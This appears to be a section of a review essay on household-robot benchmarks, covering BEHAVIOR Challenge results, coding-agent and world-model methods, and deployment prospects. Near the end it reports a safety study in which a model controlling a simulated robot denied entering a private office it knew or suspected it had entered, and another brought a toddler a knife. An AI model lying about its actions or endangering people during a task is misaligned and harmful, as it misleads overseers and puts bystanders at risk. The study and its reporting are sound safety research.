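*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a small trial of how the delay affects household tasks. Astra controlled a two-armed robot in a simulated apartment, where time kept running while the model worked, and received requests such as making breakfast. In one run, it correctly chose to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the choice took 8 seconds and the burner went off about 90 seconds after the egg was ready, by which time the egg had charred. In another, the robot opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying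 fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes, a mistake the delay doesn't explain. These were a few selected runs, so they give no failure rate, but a benchmark that pauses the world while the model works and checks only the refrigerator's final state would have missed both mistakes.

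## The BEHAVIOR Challenge and robots in use, 2025 and 2026

Fei-Fei Li's group also runs the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in which all teams attempt the same full-length household tasks in the BEHAVIOR-1K simulator. The organisers rerun the best entries on starting scenes that the teams have not seen, so these results are easier to trust than the figures research groups report for their own systems.

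### Fifty tasks in 2025

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) used 50 of the benchmark's 1,000 activities, including cooking, cleaning and installing things. Teams could train on 10,000 demonstrations, more than 1,200 hours in all, which people had recorded by remotely controlling the simulated robot. The robot, a Galaxea R1 Pro, has a wheeled base, a torso that bends and two arms with grippers. The average demonstration took 6.6 minutes, and each entry was allowed twice the average time people had needed for the same task.

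The organisers ranked entries by average Q-score, which gives partial credit for the goal conditions a robot meets. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 18 entries. The Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won with 0.260 on the hidden scenes and completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts. Comet, a team at Nvidia, followed with 0.251, and four entries scored zero. Three entries competed in a separate track where the robot could get the exact position of any object from the simulator. The best of them scored 0.095, so exact positions apparently helped little without reliable movement.

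The winner's two figures also show how its failures went. A complete attempt scores 1, so the average Q-score has two parts:

Q = s + (1 − s) · q

Here *s* is the success rate and *q* is the average score of the failed attempts. With Q = 0.260 and *s* = 0.124, *q* is about 0.16, so the failed attempts met about a sixth of their goal conditions on average. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) selects six long tasks on which the 2025 entries had struggled. It reports that the winner averaged 0.082 on these tasks and the third-place team scored zero on all six.

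### A winning robot that took no instructions

Both leading entries started from π0.5, which normally receives its task as a sentence. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their winning entry replaced the sentence with a task code, a list of numbers that stands for one of the 50 tasks. Training adjusts the code along with the rest of the network.

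The competition's rules made this a sensible choice. The organisers gave each entry the number of the current task, and every test task was one of the 50 in the training data, so a written instruction would have added no information. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, add that VLAs often follow instructions poorly, which is another reason for the choice. However, the winning robot could not have responded to any request outside those 50 tasks.

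The network also has to track its progress through the task, because a closed refrigerator looks the same before the robot fetches the milk and after it puts the milk away. The winning team cut each demonstration into 5 to 15 equal slices of time and trained the network to estimate the current slice from the images. The software took a vote over these estimates to track the stage of the task, which then influenced the robot's movement. The team also wrote some rules by hand. One reopened the gripper if it closed without catching anything, and another, according to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), applied only to a task with a radio.

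Larchenko and colleagues later found that the equal slices did not match the real steps of the tasks well. On average, only half of the images in a slice belonged to its most common step. For 2026 they replaced 1,093 slices with 413 stages based on labelled steps. They also gave each new task a starting code by averaging the codes of similar old tasks. The code for freezing fruit, for example, began as a mixture of the codes for freezing pies, clearing food into the fridge and storing food. The new policy scored 0.371 on the 50 old tasks, up from 0.260. The team credits longer training and the additional demonstrations, among other changes.

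### A hundred tasks in 2026

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and the number of demonstrations to 20,000, and added four scenes to the original three. The time limit fell from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, which cut a robot's average allowance from about 13 minutes to 9. The number of entries rose from 18 to 57, according to Machine Heart's article *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (NetEase, 2026). Under the rules, the organisers ran only the top few entries on hidden scenes because they had limited computing power. Each of those entries made 20 attempts at each task, or 2,000 in all.

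He and colleagues reproduce the official results for the first six places:

| Place | Team | Method | Q-score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | Programs written by coding agents, and trained policies | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | World action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | World action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | Trained policy with a supervising vision-language model | 0.498 | 32.0% |
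| 5 | Autolab | Trained policy | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 6 | XYRobot | VLA with a self-improvement method | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The best success rate was almost four times the previous year's, despite the shorter time limit. Easier tasks don't explain the improvement, because in the second-placed team's own tests, its system scored 0.588 on the 50 tasks from 2025, more than double the previous winner's score. It scored 0.639 on the new tasks. Failed attempts also got further. By the formula above, the winner's failed attempts met about 39 per cent of their goal conditions.

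### Programs that coding agents wrote in advance

The winner, The North Star, is a team from Huawei's Noah's Ark laboratory. A Huawei team of the same name had come fourth in 2025 with 0.120. Its new method is called HiPhys-RSI, for Hierarchical Physical Recursive Self-Improvement, and uses coding agents to build a robot program for a task before the test. As 网易 describes it, the process runs as follows:

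1. The agent reads the task description and the reference demonstrations. It then tries out the available tools to learn which actions work and which steps depend on others.
2. It writes a program that connects perception, planning and control, and includes instructions for what to do after a failure.
3. It runs the program on training scenes and examines the logs and the video. The log shows which functions the program called, and the video shows what happened to the objects. A grasping function may report success while the object is still on the table.
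4. It changes the program, or the tools underneath it, and runs it again. People can correct it at this stage.
5. It keeps the programs that work and records the conditions under which each of them, and each trained policy, is suitable. For each test task, the system chooses one of the two kinds.

The agent's weights stay frozen, so all the improvement is in the code and the notes. The finished program runs by its own checks and branches, which avoids the long waits that occurred when Astra chose every movement. ACE-CaP-0 had used coding agents in a similar way on eight real-robot tasks, but The North Star applied the idea to a hundred household tasks. Successful runs of the programs can also serve as training data for a VLA.

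The team presents this as another way to scale robots, by increasing the number of working programs instead of the size of the model. Its first place is good evidence that combining programs with trained policies works, but the overall score doesn't separate their contributions or show how much work people put into corrections. That work matters to the argument because the old objection to hand-built robot software was the effort required for every new task.

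### World action models

The teams in second and third place used world action models, which predict future video and the robot's movements together. He et al., most of whom work at the Shenzhen company Intellifusion, started from Cosmos 3, a model that handles text, images, video, sound and actions. Their 16-billion-parameter version takes in three sets of camera images from the last two seconds, the robot's joint positions, the written task and an estimate of the current stage. It produces a short stretch of predicted video and 32 movement commands, which cover about two seconds.

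The model generates both outputs by starting from random noise and removing it in four steps, much as π0.5 does for movement alone. Predicting the video should teach the network what its movements do. For example, if the gripper has closed properly on a mug, the mug should rise with the hand in the next images. Experiments on a related model, Fast-WAM, suggest that most of the benefit comes during training, because removing video from training lowered performance more than skipping video prediction while the robot was working.

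Each of the four steps also strengthens the influence of the written task. The model makes one prediction with the text and one without it, and combines them:

v = v₀ + 3 · (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the prediction without the text and v₁ is the prediction with it. If one value is 0.2 without the text and 0.3 with it, the model uses 0.5. The text therefore has more influence when the images alone would lead to a different prediction.

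This is useful because many of the tasks look alike at the start, and 17 of them begin in the same kitchen. He and colleagues trained 17 adapters, small sets of extra weights for particular tasks, and gave tasks that start in the same room different adapters. This raised the Q-score in their own tests from 0.434 to 0.494. They also trained adapters for picking, placing, opening and closing, and had the model generate five possible movements at a time. The software usually averaged these, with a majority vote on whether to open or close the gripper. Training the main model and the 17 task adapters took about 13,500 GPU-hours, or a year and a half on a single GPU.

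The final system scored 0.613 in the team's own tests and 0.615 in the official ones. He and colleagues also picked the best result for each starting scene from all their earlier tests. That selection would have scored 0.891, with 79.5 per cent of tasks complete. No single system achieved this, and some of the successes were probably luck. But some version of the system had managed most of the scenes at least once, so much of the remaining problem is reliability.

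### A language model that supervises a policy

The fourth-place entry, A²-MEAS, used a vision-language model called MetaBrain to supervise a trained policy. The policy normally moves the robot by itself. If something goes wrong, MetaBrain examines the images and the commands already executed, while other software checks details such as whether an object moves with the gripper. MetaBrain then writes a correction. A learned component uses the correction, position data and the policy's proposal to adjust the movement. Unlike SayCan's planner, MetaBrain can therefore influence how the robot changes its next grasp.

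*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the paper on this system, reports scores on the public scenes of 0.604 for the policies alone and 0.641 for the complete system. The official scores on the hidden scenes were 0.495 for the policy-only entry and 0.498 for the complete system, so supervision added almost nothing there. The paper appeared after the competition and may describe improved versions, which could explain its higher scores. Tuning on the public scenes could also explain part of the gap.

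Larchenko and colleagues also tried supervising the policy, but dropped the approach. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol checked the camera images once a second. If the policy made no progress for a while, Sol described a recovery and GPT-6 Astra took over the robot for a limited time. On one task, two supervised runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never took over in one of those runs. On two tasks that require attaching parts together, the system scored zero in all eight tests. After each recovery, control returned to the policy, which could not do the precise step.

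### GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks

The team then let Astra control the robot for whole tasks. Before the test, Astra practised each task on training scenes, using tools that could save the scene, restore it and report which goal conditions were met. It listed the hard parts and worked on them one at a time. If a part kept failing, it compared its own movements with two or three human demonstrations. When a part worked, it wrote instructions with exact commands and measurements. The team froze the whole session at the end of practice, and each test attempt started from a fresh copy.

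During the test, Astra had the same camera images, depth readings and joint positions as any other entry. It wrote short programs to look at the scene, measure positions and send one goal at a time, such as a gripper pose. Conventional software then moved the arm towards the goal, correcting its movement 30 times a second. Larchenko and colleagues think improving these tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. An early version estimated positions from the images and missed objects by centimetres, while a later one used depth data and was almost exact. Long base movements also made the robot fall over until the team limited its speed.

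Practice sometimes carried over to new scenes: in the last two days, 8 of 17 first attempts on unfamiliar layouts succeeded. The team practised 27 tasks and gave 14 of them to Astra. On those 14, Astra averaged a Q-score of 0.639, against 0.108 for the team's learned policy.

The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks on which the policy was weak, and on which either Astra had done better in the team's trials or the policy scored about zero. The selection itself therefore favoured a low average for the policy. A better policy might also have narrowed the gap, since this one scored only 0.392 over all 100 tasks, well below the second-placed system. But the selection can't explain the whole gap, because Astra still had to complete tasks that the policy almost never did.

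Using Astra on 14 tasks out of 100 could raise the overall score by at most

(0.639 − 0.108) × 14 / 100 ≈ 0.074

Astra's public submission scored 0.446 because only 106 of its 140 attempts were ready in time. It completed 27.3 per cent of tasks and came ninth. The organisers did not rerun it on hidden scenes, so these are the team's own figures.

Astra also cost far more, at tens of dollars for a typical attempt. The team's evaluation of the learned policy cost about 30 cents an attempt, or about $300 for ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks. A typical Astra attempt took 0.63 hours, about 17 times longer than the simulated task. As in the earlier tests, the simulation stopped whenever Astra was computing.

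### GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks

Another group avoided the selection problem by trying Astra on every task. He et al. summarise this trial, in which Astra used knowledge packages like those in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. With one attempt at each task, Astra completed 37 per cent within the official number of steps. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task. At a rough price of one dollar per million tokens, each task cost at least $70.

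| System | Tasks | Attempts per task | Who ran the test | Q-score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star, programs and policies | 100 | 20, hidden | Organisers | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001, world action model | 100 | 20, hidden | Organisers | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Astra with knowledge packages | 100 | 1 | The researchers | not reported | 37% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, policy alone | 100 | 10, public | The team | 0.392 | not reported |
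| Larchenko and colleagues, policy and some Astra attempts | 100 | 10, public | The team | 0.446 | 27.3% |
| Astra | 14, selected | 10 planned, public | The team | 0.639 | not reported |
| Larchenko and colleagues, policy alone | the same 14 | 10, public | The team | 0.108 | not reported |

Astra's 37 per cent is close to the second-placed system's 41.2 per cent. With 100 attempts, chance could move Astra's figure by nine or ten points in either direction, so the trial is too small to determine which system is better. It shows that a general model, without changes to its weights, can do about as well as good trained policies on long household tasks if it has demonstrations to study and almost unlimited time. The policies needed a lot of computing in advance, but they can then run with little computing and without long pauses. He and colleagues designed their system to meet a minimum speed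 in the competition and deliberately left out coding agents and similar methods.

Two other results depended heavily on which tasks were chosen and how the systems were prepared. A system in which GPT-5.5 directed π0.5 and planning software completed 43.3 per cent of attempts on six selected BEHAVIOR tasks. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 0.445 on the first ten tasks of 2025, with visual tools and prompts that people had written for each task. Neither result is strong evidence of how the same system would do on the other tasks.

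The winning entry suggests that having language models write programs for robots is more practical than having them supervise or issue every movement. A coding agent can spend hours writing a program if the program then runs quickly each time. This works best for chores that recur in familiar surroundings. For a new request in an unfamiliar house, the agent would have to do much of its work while the person waits.

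### Outside the competition

A success rate of 48.2 per cent is too low for most jobs, because a person would have to find and finish the roughly 52 chores in every 100 that the robot failed. The competition is also easier than a real home in some respects. The teams had 200 demonstrations of every test task. In 2025 the organisers changed only the robot's starting position and the positions of the objects relevant to the task, so the robot never entered an unfamiliar house.

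*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a newer benchmark with less familiar surroundings, in which general models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

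Tests on real robots have so far covered shorter tasks. A²-MEAS tested a policy on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts per task. The policy succeeded in 57.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 26.7 per cent for π0.5. In a longer test, the robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. After failures at two steps that involved handling the paper filter, the policy's own retries succeeded 14 and 8 per cent of the time. A small additional network that took account of the failed attempt raised this to 94 and 82 per cent. The gain from changing the movement after a failure was large, but it was measured at only two known steps of one task.

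*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had not been in before. Astra directed the robot by choosing among ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system stored images of places it had seen, so it could return to objects that were out of view. In one demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags and threw away milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person asked for their medicine without saying where it was, and the robot used its stored images to find it. The design resembles SayCan, but it uses a much better model and adds memory and a report after each skill. These demonstrations don't show how often the system fails.

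Safety is another obstacle to using such robots around people. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then with the model in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often misjudged their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had done so. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figures aren't estimates of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But the results show that a model's good answers about safety don't reliably predict how it will behave when controlling a robot.

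### Which robots do paid work

None of the robots in these tests was doing paid work for a customer. A record of paid work would need different figures: how many jobs the robot attempted, how many it finished and how often a person stepped in. The last figure is especially important because a remotely operated robot can look as capable on video as one that works alone.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe the robots that now make goods, drive passengers and patrol battlefields as specialised. They treat general physical AI, including robots that use multimodal models, as a separate group that has begun to show promise. Their examples from the past year are a humanoid that learned from Google's Argon model to play cornhole (a beanbag-throwing game), Astra's results against trained policies, and a route that Claude planned for a NASA rover on Mars.

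Only the rover was on a real mission, and its task suited a language model unusually well. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so engineers have to plan in advance anyway, and it makes no difference if the model takes an extra minute. Following a route also requires no grasping.

Predictions about household robots have often been wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. These mistakes are a reason to ask for operating records, but they don't show that today's forecasts are wrong, because the earlier robots had no model that could plan a chore from a spoken request.

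Robot makers also describe deployment as an unsolved problem. Cheng interviewed Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, for *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs*, which names data standards and real-world deployment as the main barriers. The article also reports that China's industry is shifting from competing over how many joints a robot has to competing over data, models and infrastructure, and whether these improve one another once robots are in use. Robots at work could supply the contact and failure data that laboratories lack, but they must first be reliable enough for somebody to put them to work.

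### China's policy

Government support can help companies through this stage, and China has made it a policy. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Hannas and colleagues' study of China's embodied AI, describes a nationwide effort backed by national and local government. Coastal cities and provinces have set up large innovation centres with ties to leading universities and technology companies. The policy aims to make the country richer by building AI into its economy, and to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, through the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment. CSET contrasts this approach to general intelligence with the American emphasis on larger language models.

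The Chinese companies Huawei and Intellifusion took the first two places in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong University laboratory worked on the methods that placed fourth and fifth. These results are evidence of technical strength, but they don't show that the policy caused it, and success in a simulator is weak evidence of how many robots are working in Chinese factories. CSET recommends that the United States and its allies follow China's progress more closely and test its claims against benchmarks.
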